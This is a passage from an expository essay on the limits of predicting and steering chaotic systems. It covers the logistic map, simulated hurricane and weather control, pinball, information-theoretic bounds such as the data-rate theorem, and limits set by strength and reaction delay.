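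Outside these exceptions, an agent past the horizon can know the correct probability of every outcome, but its measurements don't help it predict which outcome will occur. In the doubling rule, a forecaster who has used up all 20 binary digits should give the number a 50% chance of being above 1/2. That forecast is perfectly calibrated, like the one from Dawid's forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. But the mutual information between the original measurement and the outcome is now zero bits, so the measurement would give Kelly's gambler no advantage. The probabilities are still useful for decisions that depend only on long-run odds, such as choosing crops for a district or setting insurance premiums for storm damage.

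An agent can also influence outcomes past the horizon without controlling them. Someone who opens a window today disturbs the air, and if Lorenz was right, this may affect whether it rains in a particular town on a particular day next year. But nobody can predict whether opening the window will cause the rain or prevent it. If the town's usual chance of rain is 30%, it is 30% whether the window is open or shut, so the person's control over the rain is zero by the measure introduced earlier.

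## Can chaos make a system easier to steer?

Chaos amplifies deliberate pushes just as it amplifies measurement errors. A weak agent can therefore make a large difference to a chaotic system, but it can choose that difference only if it knows the system's state precisely enough.

The doubling rule shows both cases. Starting from 0.3, ten steps lead to 0.2. If an agent adds 0.0005 at the start, the ten doublings multiply that addition by 1,024, and the tenth number is about 0.71. An agent that knows the starting number exactly can therefore decide whether the tenth number is above 1/2, so its control over that outcome is 1. Suppose another agent knows only that the starting number lies in a range 1/1,024 wide. Adding 0.0005 still moves the tenth number by about half the full range. But for this agent, the tenth number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 with or without the addition,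 so its control is 0.

Small pushes achieve much less in systems that aren't chaotic. In their review of the field, *The control of chaos*, Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000) note that without chaos, a push must usually be about as large as the change it is supposed to produce. For example, someone who wants a clock to run six hours ahead has to move its hands by six hours.

### Balancing on an unstable point

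Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) showed in *Controlling Chaos* how small, well-timed adjustments can hold a chaotic system in a regular pattern. A chaotic system typically has infinitely many repeating patterns that it could follow forever if nothing disturbed it. All are unstable, like a pencil standing on its point, but the system sooner or later comes close to each one as it wanders. The agent picks a pattern, waits until the system is near it, and makes small corrections to keep the system there.

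Boccaletti and colleagues illustrate the method with the logistic map, a simple model of a population that grows and then runs short of food:

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ(1 − xₙ)

Here xₙ is the population in year n as a share of the largest possible population, and r is a growth rate. At r = 3.9, the population changes chaotically. Suppose an agent can move r up or down by as much as 0.03 each year, perhaps by adjusting the food supply.

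The simplest pattern to maintain is a fixed point, a population that stays the same from year to year. Setting xₙ₊₁ = xₙ gives x* = 1 − 1/r, or about 0.744. Let d be the population's deviation from this point. If the agent does nothing, next year's deviation will be about −1.9d, because the slope of the map at the fixed point is r(1 − 2x*) = −1.9. A population that is slightly too high this year will be too low next year by nearly twice as much.

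Changing r by a small amount Δr shifts next year's population by about x*(1 − x*)Δr, or 0.191Δr. The agent wants this shift to cancel the deviation:

−1.9d + 0.191Δr = 0, so Δr ≈ 9.97d

Since the agent can change r by at most 0.03, it must wait until the population is within about 0.003 (0.03/9.97) of the fixed point. Suppose the population reaches 0.7456, which is 0.002 too high. Without a correction, it would be at about 0.55 seven years later. If the agent raises r to 3.92 for one year, the population lands within 0.0001 of the fixed point, and the next correction to r is smaller than 0.001. The agent has to keep watching and correcting, but the corrections are tiny unless something disturbs the population.

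If the population were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, it would take about 170 years on average to enter a window 0.006 wide. Halving the permitted change in r halves the window and doubles the wait. In systems with more variables, the wait grows even faster as the permitted change shrinks. Random disturbances can also knock the system out of the window, and then the agent has to wait again. In simulations by Ott and colleagues, a noisy system stayed near the chosen point most of the time, with occasional bursts of chaos that became rarer as the noise got weaker.

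The agent can estimate the fixed point, the slope and the effect of r from past measurements, so it doesn't need to know the equations. Experimenters first used the method in 1990 on a flexible magnetic ribbon, which they could switch between two repeating motions at will. Boccaletti and colleagues describe later successes with lasers, a chemical reaction and a rabbit's heart.

Ott and colleagues thought chaos could be worth building into a machine, since tiny adjustments could then switch one device between many kinds of behaviour. But these adjustments can only select patterns that the system already has. For example, changing r by 0.03 cannot hold the population at 0.5, because a population of 0.5 is followed by one of about 0.975.

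### Reaching a chosen state sooner

An agent can shorten the wait by steering the system towards the window, which is called targeting. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) worked out a simple targeting procedure for systems that behave roughly like a one-variable map, and showed that it works even with some noise.

Suppose the population is now 0.3. If r stays at 3.9, the population will be about 0.58 in eight years. If the agent sets r to 3.8893 in the first year only, the population will be about 0.744 in eight years, and the agent can start holding it there. This change of about 0.01 in r lowers the next year's population by 0.002, and the map makes that difference about 70 times as large by the eighth year. According to Boccaletti and colleagues, targeting can cut the waiting time by orders of magnitude.

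The same stretching also magnifies the agent's errors. To put the population inside the window with this one adjustment, the agent must know the starting value of 0.3 to within about 0.00003. An agent that measures the population again every year can start with a rougher figure and make corrections as it goes.

Spacecraft navigators exploit a similar sensitivity. NASA launched the probe ISEE-3 in 1978 to study the solar wind from an orbit around a point between the Earth and the Sun. Such orbits are unstable, so a spacecraft can leave one with small engine burns. In 1982 NASA moved ISEE-3 out of its orbit and began a series of passes by the Moon. The fifth, in December 1983, took the probe about 120 kilometres above the surface and sent it towards the comet Giacobini–Zinner. In September 1985 it became the first spacecraft to visit a comet when it flew through Giacobini–Zinner's tail. The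 engines set up each pass by the Moon, whose gravity then produced much of the change in course. The navigators could track the probe precisely and correct its path between passes, which nobody can do with a storm.

### Steering simulated weather

The limits of forecasting make it hard to steer the weather with small pushes. By the reasoning behind the prediction horizon, a single push of size d takes about log₂(Δ/d)/λ steps to grow into a difference of size Δ. If d is smaller than the error in the agent's estimate of the state, the difference becomes large only after the horizon, when the agent can no longer predict which push would have which effect. Miyoshi (2026), in *A duality principle for chaotic systems*, calls this an apparent paradox. An agent can avoid this problem by pushing harder, or by pushing repeatedly and observing the system between pushes.

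The meteorologist Ross Hoffman argued in 2002 that small, well-chosen changes might steer the atmosphere, and researchers then tested the idea on simulated hurricanes. In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) see two weaknesses in most of this work. The studies typically altered conditions across a whole storm. They also treated one simulation as the true future, even beyond the point where anyone could have forecast it, which avoids the problem of steering a storm whose future is uncertain.

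*Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor* (Miyoshi and Sun, 2022) tested a controller without this foresight. It used Lorenz's three-equation model from 1963, in which the state circles within one of two "wings" and switches between them at irregular times. The goal was to keep the state in one wing. The controller received only noisy measurements, with a typical error of 1.4 in each variable, and used them to estimate the state with a typical error of 0.32. Every eight steps, it ran three forecasts from slightly different starting states. If any forecast showed a switch, the controller nudged the system on each of the next seven steps, in a direction calculated from the difference between a forecast that switched and one that didn't.

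Miyoshi and Sun ran 40 trials for each size of nudge and counted a trial as a success if the system stayed in one wing for 8,000 steps (more than 100 circuits). The table gives results for forecasts extending about four circuits ahead. Without control, the system moves an average of 0.96 per step.

| Size of each nudge | Share of an average uncontrolled step | Successful trials out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
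| 0.02 | 2% | 2 |
| 0.03 | 3% | 39 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 39 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 33 |
| 0.4 | 42% | 20 |

Nudges in random directions were ineffective, so the controller's success came from knowing which way to push, and also from nudging repeatedly. A nudge of 0.03 is about a tenth of the error in the estimated state, and many rounds of small nudges failed to prevent the predicted switch on their own. But leaving those rounds out sharply reduced success rates. Large nudges did worse partly because they could do harm when the forecasts wrongly predicted a switch, whereas small nudges did not.

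Control also depended on the length of the forecasts. It rarely worked when they covered less than about 2.5 circuits, which is close to the average time a switch takes to develop.

More accurate knowledge of the state didn't always help. When the controller could measure only one of the three variables, its typical error rose from 0.32 to 0.91, yet it succeeded in all 40 trials with nudges of 0.03, 0.05 or 0.1. Perhaps its forecasts spread more widely and so gave earlier warning of a possible switch, though Miyoshi and Sun don't offer this explanation.

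Later studies improved on the method. Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023), in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, used small nudges to avoid extreme events in another simplified model. Sawada (2024), in *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems*, combined information from all the forecasts instead of comparing just two, and controlled the system better with smaller nudges. Nagai, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the effectiveness of an intervention strategy*, returned to the three-equation model and used a standard engineering technique that repeatedly calculates the best series of nudges over the forecast period and applies only the first. This technique succeeded more often than Miyoshi and Sun's method when forecasts were short and nudges had to be weak.

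Sawada and colleagues then tried to weaken a tropical cyclone in a realistic weather model. Every hour for three days, their controller removed water vapour from the air just above the sea, about 250 kilometres from the storm's centre. The drier air weakened the thunderstorms around the eye, which power the storm. The researchers tried six settings that confined the intervention to smaller and smaller areas, and the storm weakened in all but the most restrictive. At any one time the treated area could be under 1,000 square kilometres, whereas cooling the ocean had required treating about 100,000 in an earlier study.

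These results come from a single simulated storm, and the researchers left measuring the overall success rate for later work. The controller's target was only to raise the central pressure from about 955 to 960 hectopascals, a modest weakening of the storm. It had measurements of wind, humidity and temperature every 10 kilometres, with very small errors. The interventions covered small areas but were strong, removing about 0.5 grams of water vapour per kilogram of air, equivalent to cutting evaporation from the sea by a quarter to a half. A chemical film on the water might do that under ideal conditions, but a crew would have to keep moving it around the storm.

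Simulated storms can be very sensitive to particular disturbances. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) used FuXi, an AI weather model, to search for the changes to the starting state that would most alter five-day forecasts of 12 cyclones. One set of changes turned a northbound typhoon west and moved its track by more than 1,400 kilometres. The changes developed similarly in a physics-based model, so their effects don't seem to be a quirk of the AI model. But the search allowed any physically possible change to the starting weather, whether or not people could make it.

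Interventions also work much better in some places than in others. *Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Optimization Methods for Weather Intervention Design* (2025) simulated interventions to reduce rainfall. Those made in the upper atmosphere had little effect, so the paper limited its later tests to the air near the ground.

A real controller could act on only a small part of the atmosphere, while the rest went its own way. Sawada (2026), in *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems*, simulated a chaotic pattern on a square and tried to make a patch covering 1/256 of it follow a chosen course. When strong, closely spaced controls covered the whole square, the entire pattern followed its target. When the same controls covered only the patch, they worked briefly, and then errors flowed in from outside and took over. Sawada estimates that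 the controls keep the patch at least as close to its target as it was at the start for a time

T ≈ (1/λ) ln[(γ + λ)e_in / (b e_out)]

Here e_in and e_out are the initial gaps between the actual and desired states inside and outside the patch. The controls shrink the gap inside at rate γ, the gap outside grows at rate λ (in natural-logarithm units here, not bits), and b is how strongly the outside affects the patch. Like the prediction horizon, the time grows only logarithmically, so making γ + λ ten times larger, with λ unchanged, adds only 2.3/λ to it.

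Under the formula, targets that differ from the natural weather only inside the patch are better candidates, because e_out is then small. An isolated rain cloud, for example, is a better candidate than a storm that depends on winds across a continent. Sawada considers it infeasible to make the whole atmosphere follow a chosen course. Forecasters keep their models close to the real weather only by making large changes to the simulated air across the globe, and nobody can make such changes to real air.

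### Attempts in the real atmosphere

Nobody has yet shown that they can steer real weather by exploiting chaos. In September 1961, an aircrew seeded the wall of cloud around the eye of Hurricane Esther with eight canisters of silver iodide, which provides particles on which ice can form. A second aircraft then measured weaker winds nearby. The US government then ran Project Stormfury, which lasted until the early 1980s but never confirmed that seeding weakens hurricanes. Storms change so much by themselves that researchers couldn't tell which changes the seeding had caused.

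Cloud seeding has a better record at increasing rain and snow, particularly over mountains. But it relies on adding ice particles to a cloud that already contains supercooled water (liquid water below freezing), so the agent needs to find a suitable cloud rather than predict how a small disturbance will spread.

Japan's Moonshot programme, which aims to make heavy rain less intense by 2050, has funded much of the recent research on simulated control and has also started fieldwork. Kotsuki, Yasunaga and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-Time Remote-Sensing-Guided Decision-Support Framework for Cloud-Seeding Operations*, describe flights over Toyama Bay in January 2026. On 13 January, a team on the ground picked out a growing cloud that lasted only about 20 minutes. A satellite took an image every two and a half minutes, but each one reached the team 5 to 10 minutes late, and the team could talk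 to the aircraft's crew only by satellite phone. The crew managed to drop dry ice just before the cloud began to break up naturally.

The campaign released only 30 kilograms of dry ice, which simulations had indicated was unlikely to affect the snowfall much, so Kotsuki and colleagues do not claim to have changed the weather. They were testing whether a crew could find and reach the right cloud in time, and they narrowly succeeded. The simulated cyclone controller, by contrast, received fresh measurements every hour and acted on them at once.

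### Is a limit on prediction a limit on skill?

Heninger calculated that nobody can predict a pinball's path beyond about 12 bounces. He argued that if players can't predict the ball, they can't plan a strategy that works consistently. But he also noted that experts keep the ball from spending much time in the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. They catch it on a flipper and aim it carefully at a ramp that scores points and sends it back to them.

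Critics replied that this concession defeats the conclusion. The 12-bounce limit applies to a player who aims the ball once and then leaves it alone. An expert's score depends on how reliably they can trap the ball and repeat a good shot, which the calculation doesn't limit. If it had given 120 bounces instead of 12, experts would play the same way and score about as well.

One critic added that an agent can make up for poor predictions by acting faster. The hot gas in a fusion reactor is highly chaotic, but fairly simple controllers can contain it because they react before disturbances can grow. In the population example, suppose the agent measures the population with an error of 0.0001. If it corrects r every year, the error grows to only about 0.0002 between corrections. If it corrects r every ten years, the error grows to 0.0001 × 1.9¹⁰, or about 0.06, which is far outside the window.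 Similarly, a pinball player who could touch the ball after every bounce would need to predict only one bounce at a time.

An agent may also be able to change the system itself. Someone who cared only about the score could guide the ball with a magnet or add more flippers. The same critic suggested that a government worried about hurricanes could stop subsidising insurance for houses on exposed coasts, so that fewer people would live there when a storm arrived.

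Miyoshi and Sun suggest that their controller's nudges pull the simulated system towards more stable regions, which also seems to be part of why the controller works. With nudges of 0.05, the system moved only about 60% as far per step as it did without control. Miyoshi's 2026 paper builds on this idea by choosing a target course that is easier to follow than the system's natural one.

The critics' reply is convincing for pinball. Whether it applies to other systems depends on whether they have something like a flipper, a place where the agent can regain control with little effort, and whether the agent can get there in time. Pinball tables have flippers because designers want people to be able to play. The atmosphere wasn't designed, so there is no similar reason to expect it to have them.

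### Losing contact and meeting resistance

A reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay proposed calling chaotic systems "steerable systems", because an agent that knows the state and the rules well enough can direct them with arbitrarily weak pushes. Other readers answered that the agent has to keep steering. Suppose the agent in the population example stops adjusting r when the population is within 0.00001 of the fixed point. The deviation grows by a factor of 1.9 each year, so after about 14 years the population is 0.1 away and soon moves chaotically again. The earlier steering still affects later values, but the agent can't predict how, so it no longer controls them.

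Steering can have a lasting effect if it brings the system into a stable region. In the pinball table with two separate chambers, a player who guides the ball into the left one can stop steering and the ball will stay there, though the player still won't know where in the chamber it is. One of the readers suggested a more ambitious version, in which the agent builds a mechanism into the system that keeps monitoring and correcting it after the agent leaves, as a thermostat does in an empty house.

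Other agents can also undo the steering. Suppose a second agent wants the population to keep fluctuating and can move r by as much as the first. If it acts after the first agent each year, it can reverse every correction. It only needs to see the latest change in r, and doesn't have to predict the population years ahead or understand the first agent's plan. Even a carefully calculated push is easy to cancel before it grows into a large difference. Another agent can make itself hard to steer by basing some of its choices on random numbers that nobody else can see or influence.

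## How much information and strength does control require?

An agent must keep measuring a chaotic population to hold it steady. The required accuracy depends on how fast errors grow, and can be calculated in bits using information theory. Some actions require no measurements. There are also situations from which an agent cannot recover, however much it knows.

### Entropy and mutual information

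Entropy and mutual information, which gave the value of a tip in Kelly's betting problem, also apply to control. If a system is in state x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A lamp that is equally likely to be on or off has an entropy of 1 bit. If the lamp has a 90% chance of being off, its entropy is only 0.47 bits, because someone who guesses "off" will usually be right. When the state is certain, the entropy is zero.

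The mutual information between the state and a sensor reading C is

I(X; C) = H(X) − H(X | C)

Here H(X | C) is the average entropy of X that remains after someone learns C. Suppose a sensor reports on the 50/50 lamp and is wrong 10% of the time. After a reading, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the sensor provides 0.53 bits of information.

### The most that feedback can add

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on what an agent can gain by observing a system before acting on it. If X is the state before the action and X′ the state after it, then

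H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

The left side is the reduction in entropy that feedback achieves. ΔH_open is the largest reduction any fixed action can achieve without observation, and I(X; C) is the information about the state that the controller uses to choose its action. Each bit of information therefore lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

The proof treats feedback as a collection of fixed actions. Given a particular reading, the controller carries out one action, as an open-loop controller would, but starts from a narrower range of possible states. Its uncertainty before acting is, on average, H(X) − I(X; C). One action can remove at most ΔH_open of this, so someone who knows the reading is left with an average uncertainty of at least H(X) − I(X; C) − ΔH_open. Someone who doesn't know the reading is at least as uncertain on average, and rearranging the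 terms gives the theorem.

Touchette and Lloyd's later paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, makes clear that ΔH_open must be the largest reduction from any starting distribution, not just the actual one. Suppose a marble is equally likely to be in any of four boxes, which is 2 bits of entropy. One lever moves a marble from box 1 or 2 into box 1 and leaves boxes 3 and 4 alone. A second lever moves a marble from box 3 or 4 into box 1, from box 1 to box 3, and from box 2 to box 4. Pulling either lever without knowing where the marble is removes only half a bit. But an agent that learns which pair of boxes holds the marble, which is 1 bit of information, can always get it into box 1, removing all 2 bits. This is within the limit because ΔH_open is 1 bit, the amount a lever removes when the marble is known to be in the pair that the lever empties into box 1.

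### Switching on a lamp

Suppose an agent wants a lamp in another room to be on and can press a button once. The table shows the best the agent can do with two kinds of button.

| Chance the lamp starts on | Effect of the button | What the agent observes | Best chance the lamp ends on | Entropy before and after (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Flips the lamp | Nothing | 50% | 1 → 1 |
| 50% | Flips the lamp | The lamp | 100% | 1 → 0 |
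| 50% | Flips the lamp | A sensor that is wrong 10% of the time | 90% | 1 → 0.47 |
| 50% | Turns the lamp on | Nothing | 100% | 1 → 0 |
| 10% | Flips the lamp | Nothing | 90% | 0.47 → 0.47 |
| 10% | Flips the lamp | A sensor that is wrong 10% of the time | 90% | 0.47 → 0.47 |

If a lamp is equally likely to start on or off and a button flips it, the lamp ends up on half the time whether or not the agent presses the button. The agent knows the odds exactly and pressing always changes the lamp, but its control is 0 by the measure introduced earlier. Seeing the lamp would give the agent one bit of information. It could then press only when the lamp is off, which would remove one bit of entropy and raise its control to 1.

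If a button turns the lamp on whatever its present state, the agent doesn't need to observe the lamp first. This kind of action leads from several possible states to the same one, so it reduces entropy by itself.

If the lamp is off with probability 90%, flipping it without checking its state raises the chance that it is on from 10% to 90%. This gives the agent a control of 0.8 over the lamp, but the entropy stays at 0.47 bits because the flip only swaps the two probabilities. Touchette and Lloyd describe the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite to control. That is true if control means forcing an uncertain system into a known state, but not if it means changing the probability of an outcome, as it does here.

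In the last row, the sensor provides 0.21 bits of information, but they don't help the agent. If the sensor reads "off", the lamp is almost certainly off and the agent should press. If it reads "on", the lamp is equally likely to be on or off, so pressing does no harm. The agent can therefore press every time, as it would have done without the sensor.

### From entropy to goals

*Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (Bania, 2019) proves a limit that applies directly to an agent's goal, such as keeping its distance from a target low. Feedback can beat the best fixed plan only if the agent's actions carry information about the state, and the amount of information limits the improvement. For the lamp that is off at the start 90% of the time, the best fixed plan already succeeds 90% of the time, and the agent can do better only with information about the lamp's state.

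In one of Bania's examples, an agent makes a noisy measurement of an object's position and then moves the object once towards a target. If the positions and measurement errors follow bell curves, each bit of information can at best halve the object's typical distance from the target, so three bits can at best reduce it to an eighth.

Sometimes an agent must act to get the information it needs. In another of Bania's examples, an object is one unit from its target and the agent has two moves, but the agent's controls may work backwards. If the controls are as likely to work backwards as normally, any fixed plan that shifts the object increases its squared distance from the target on average, so the best fixed plan leaves the object where it is. With feedback, the agent can make any small first move, see which way the object goes, and reach the target exactly with the second.

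Touchette and Lloyd's theorem covers a single step. Bania calls the multi-step version "very weak" because it adds up the information behind each action but leaves out how earlier measurements affect later actions. Some strategies may therefore violate it. For systems that an agent must control indefinitely, the data-rate theorem gives a more useful limit.

### The data-rate theorem

Suppose an agent wants to keep a number x near zero, and x changes at each step according to

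x′ = ax + u

where u is the agent's correction and a is greater than 1, so that x moves away from zero if the agent does nothing. According to the data-rate theorem, the agent can keep x within fixed limits only if it receives, on average, more than log₂ a bits per step about the state. For a = 1.5, it needs more than 0.585 bits.

To see why, suppose the agent knows only that x lies somewhere in a range of width w. After one step, the range is 1.5w wide. The correction can shift the range but cannot shrink it, so only new information can narrow it. The answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question halves it. If the agent gets one answer every two steps, or 0.5 bits per step, the width is multiplied by 1.5²/2 = 1.125 over the two steps, so the range keeps growing. With two answers every three steps, or 0.67 bits per step, the factor is 1.5³/4 = 0.84 over the three steps, and the range shrinks.

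*Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (Kawan and Yüksel, 2019) traces the theorem's first versions to Wong and Brockett and to Baillieul. If a system can drift in several directions, the agent needs more bits per step than the sum of log₂ of the growth factor for each direction in which deviations grow. Directions in which deviations die out on their own add nothing. A system whose deviations grow by a factor of 1.5 in one direction and 3 in another therefore requires more than 0.585 + 1.585 = 2.17 bits per step.

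In practice, an agent may receive one of a fixed number of possible messages at each step. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) prove in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that the smallest number of possible messages that can stabilize the system is the first whole number above a. For a = 1.5 that number is two, so it's enough for the agent to learn at each step whether x is positive or negative.

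For example, suppose x lies between −4 and 4, and random disturbances also change it by up to 0.1 at each step. If the agent learns that x is positive, it knows that 1.5x lies between 0 and 6. Subtracting 3 leaves a range from −3 to 3, or −3.1 to 3.1 with the disturbance. Repeating this shrinks the limits to ±2.43, then ±1.92, and eventually close to ±0.4, since 0.1/(1 − 1.5/2) = 0.4. No other use of the same messages can guarantee a tighter final limit.

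A single very large disturbance would defeat this scheme by pushing x far outside the range the agent assumes. Kostina and colleagues therefore have the agent occasionally use a message to check whether x is still in the expected range. If it isn't, the agent stops making corrections and tests larger and larger ranges until it finds x again. They prove that one yes-or-no message per step is still enough to keep the average size of x within limits for any a below 2, as long as huge disturbances are rare enough.

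### Bits for chaotic systems

Controlling a chaotic system takes information for the same reason. Touchette and Lloyd simulated the Ott–Grebogi–Yorke method on the logistic map, the population model from the previous section. At a growth rate of r = 3.929, the map's Lyapunov exponent is about 0.79 bits per year, so uncertainty about the population grows on average by a factor of 2^0.79 ≈ 1.73 each year. To keep the population within a range of a given width, the agent must therefore measure it to within about 1/1.73 of that width.

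The researchers tested this on about 10,000 simulated populations. When the sensor reported which of many small intervals the population was in, the controller came close to the theoretical limit. Part of the remaining gap is probably because errors at the fixed point grow by a factor of 1.93 a year, more than the map's average. When the sensor instead added bell-curve noise, the controller did clearly worse than the limit.

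Heninger calculated that errors in pinball grow at least fivefold per bounce. An agent that could nudge the ball after every bounce would therefore need at least log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits per bounce to keep it on a chosen path. In the simple one-variable model, six possible messages per bounce would be enough.

Predicting 100 bounces from a single measurement requires at least 232 bits of information, which means locating the ball to within about 10⁻⁷¹ metres, far less than the width of an atom. The agent that nudges the ball needs the same total over 100 bounces, but it can collect the information a little at a time with easy measurements.

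### Instability that costs nothing

The data-rate theorem concerns holding a system near one state. An agent that only wants to keep it within some region may need much less information. *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer* (Kawan, 2020) shows that the required rate for a broad class of chaotic systems is at least the total instability minus the part that never pushes the system out of the region.

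Under the doubling rule, for example, errors double at every step, but the number always stays between 0 and 1. An agent therefore needs no information to keep the number in that range, but needs at least one bit per step to hold it near a particular value.

Suppose each step stretches small differences threefold, and a third of the states in the wanted region leave it at each step unless the agent intervenes. The total instability is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits per step. One bit of that only moves states within the region, so the agent needs at least 0.585 bits per step. Counting plans gives the same answer. Any fixed plan of small adjustments keeps at most (2/3)ⁿ of the starting states inside for n steps. To cover every starting state, the agent needs at least (3/2)ⁿ plans, and choosing among them takes at least n × log₂(3/2) = 0.585n bits.

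Kawan's result is a lower limit, and he shows that an agent can achieve it in two extreme cases. In one, all the instability pushes the system out of the region. In the other, the region contains an attractor, a set of states that the system moves towards by itself. The agent has to steer the system close enough to the attractor, but needs no continuing supply of information.

### Limits on strength

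Information is useless to an agent too weak to act on it. Suppose the correction u in the earlier system x′ = 1.5x + u can be at most 1 in either direction. If x is 2, it would grow to 3 without a correction, and the strongest correction only keeps it at 2. From 1.9, the strongest corrections take x to 1.85, then 1.78, and eventually back to zero. From 2.1, they take it to 2.15, then 2.23, and it keeps growing without limit. No controller can bring back a state beyond 2, even with perfect measurements and unlimited computation.

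In general, the agent can recover only from states closer to zero than

(largest correction) / (a − 1)

Doubling the agent's strength doubles this distance. Random disturbances shrink it. If they can push x outwards by 0.1 at each step, the agent can be sure of recovering only from states within 1.8. *Saturated feedback stabilizability to trajectories for the Schlögl parabolic equation* (2021) proves that an agent can stabilise a similar one-variable system from every starting state if its corrections can be any size, but not if their size has a fixed limit, however large.

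When the size of corrections is limited, an agent with poor information can recover from a smaller range of starting values. In the scheme that uses only the sign of x, the agent must correct by 0.75 times the largest possible value of x. If corrections cannot exceed 1, the scheme works only when x starts within about 1.33 of zero. With exact measurements, the agent could recover when x starts nearly 2 away from zero.

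Even an agent that can make corrections of any size may fail to stabilise a system if the effects of those corrections are too uncertain. Ranade and Sahai (2017), in *Control Capacity*, study this case and define a control capacity in bits per step, which plays the same role for actions that the data rate plays for observations. The agent can stabilise the system if this capacity is greater than log₂ a.

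Suppose each correction works as intended with probability p and otherwise does nothing. The capacity for keeping the average of x² within limits is then −½ log₂(1 − p). For a = 1.5, corrections must work more than 56% of the time, and better measurements of x would not lower this threshold. If the controls instead reversed direction at random at every step, this capacity would be zero, because a correction would be as likely to push x away as to bring it back. An agent that learned the direction just before each step could control the system again.

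### Can speed, prediction and strength replace one another?

The critic who mentioned fusion reactors in the pinball debate also claimed that speed, quality of prediction and strength can substitute for one another. On this view, an agent can manage with poor predictions and weak interventions if it acts fast enough, or act slowly if it predicts well enough.

Acting sooner reduces the strength an agent needs. In the system with a = 1.5, a disturbance of 0.1 grows to 0.15 after one step and to 5.8 after ten. An agent whose corrections cannot exceed 1 can easily cancel the disturbance at first, but after ten steps it is far too large to cancel.

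Acting more often lets the agent use many rough measurements instead of a few precise ones, but it doesn't reduce the information the agent needs per second. If x grows by a factor of 1.5 each second and the agent acts four times a second, x grows by a factor of only about 1.107 between actions. The agent then needs 0.146 bits per action instead of 0.585, but it still needs 0.585 bits per second.

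Accurate measurements also cannot make up for delay. Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures*, model a mountain biker who is trying to stay in the middle of a trail. Bumps and bends can each push the rider off course by up to one unit per step. If the rider reacts after a delay of T steps and can use R bits per step, the largest error is at least

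max(0, T) + 1/(2^R − 1)

With a delay of three steps and three bits per step, this limit is 3.14 units. Increasing the information to ten bits per step reduces it only to 3.001. If the rider can see each bend three steps earlier, however, the warning offsets the delay, so T falls to zero and the limit with three bits is 0.14. Advance warning can therefore make up for slow reactions to bends, but not to bumps that the rider notices only on hitting them.

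Nakahira and colleagues tested the model by having people use a steering wheel to follow a winding trail on a screen. They delayed the display, made the steering coarser, or did both. The error with both changes was roughly the sum of the errors from each change alone, as the formula implies, though only four people took part.

The researchers argue that the nervous system makes a similar trade-off. A nerve of a given thickness can have a few thick fibres, which are fast, or many thin ones, which carry more information. The nerve that reports head movements has about 20,000 thick fibres, and the eyes respond to its signals within about 10 milliseconds. The optic nerve has about a million thinner fibres, and the eyes take about 100 milliseconds to respond to what they see. As a result, a hand waved from side to side starts to blur at one or two waves per second, but a still hand looks sharp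 until the head shakes about 20 times per second.

Delay does more damage when errors grow by themselves. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, consider a person balancing a stick upright on one palm. Let τ be the person's reaction delay and p the rate at which the stick falls away from vertical. Whatever strategy the person uses, some errors in judging the stick's position will grow by a factor of at least

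e^(τp)

For a light stick, p is √(g/l), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and l is two thirds of the stick's length. With a typical delay of 0.3 seconds, the factor is about 2.6 for a 1.5-metre stick and nearly 20 for a 15-centimetre stick, which is why short sticks are harder to balance. Halving the delay would cut the short stick's factor to about 4.4.

These figures assume that the person watches a point at least two thirds of the way up the stick. Watching a point one third of the way up multiplies the factor by another 5.8, because the stick can swing while that point hardly seems to move.

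A better strategy can change which errors grow, but it can't stop all of them from growing, because suppressing errors at some frequencies makes errors at other frequencies worse. Stein (1989), in *Respect the Unstable*, drew control engineers' attention to limits of this kind, which the engineer Hendrik Bode had discovered decades earlier.

Fusion reactors support the critic's claim only in part. Many of them squeeze hot gas, or plasma, into a tall shape that tends to drift up or down faster and faster, so magnetic coils have to push it back. Suppose the drift grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7, every 10 milliseconds. The controller then needs at least 144 bits of information per second, which is tiny for modern electronics. The e^(τp) factor is only 1.1 with a delay of 1 millisecond, so a simple controller may be good enough, but it rises to about 20 with a delay of 30 milliseconds. Even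 a very fast controller has to keep measuring the plasma, and its coils have limited power, so they can't bring the plasma back if it drifts too far.

The critic's best example is Kapitza's pendulum, a rigid pendulum that stays upright when a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough. The motor needs no sensor, so speed and strength completely replace observation. For a pendulum of length l, the pivot's top speed must exceed √(2gl). If l is 20 centimetres and the pivot moves 1 centimetre either way, the motor has to shake it about 32 times a second. The motor must also be strong, because the pivot's peak acceleration is about 40 times that of gravity.

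The shaking makes the upright position stable, so with a little friction the pendulum settles there from any nearby angle. Like the button that always turns the lamp on, the shaking brings many starting states to the same final state. According to the forum post *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, fast vibration can even hold up a double pendulum, which moves chaotically when it swings freely. But vertical shaking stabilises only the upright position, so to hold the pendulum at a 45-degree slant, the agent would have to shake it in a different direction or go back to measuring and correcting.

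## When does limited computation block control despite a correct model?

An agent may have a correct model of a system, good measurements and the means to act, and still fail because it cannot work out what to do in time. Someone trying to open an encrypted file may know exactly how the encryption works and be able to test any key almost instantly. But a typical key is 128 bits long, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible keys. If the attacker can only try them one by one, a computer that tests a trillion keys a second will need about five billion billion years on average to find the right one.

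### Rules, probabilities and policies

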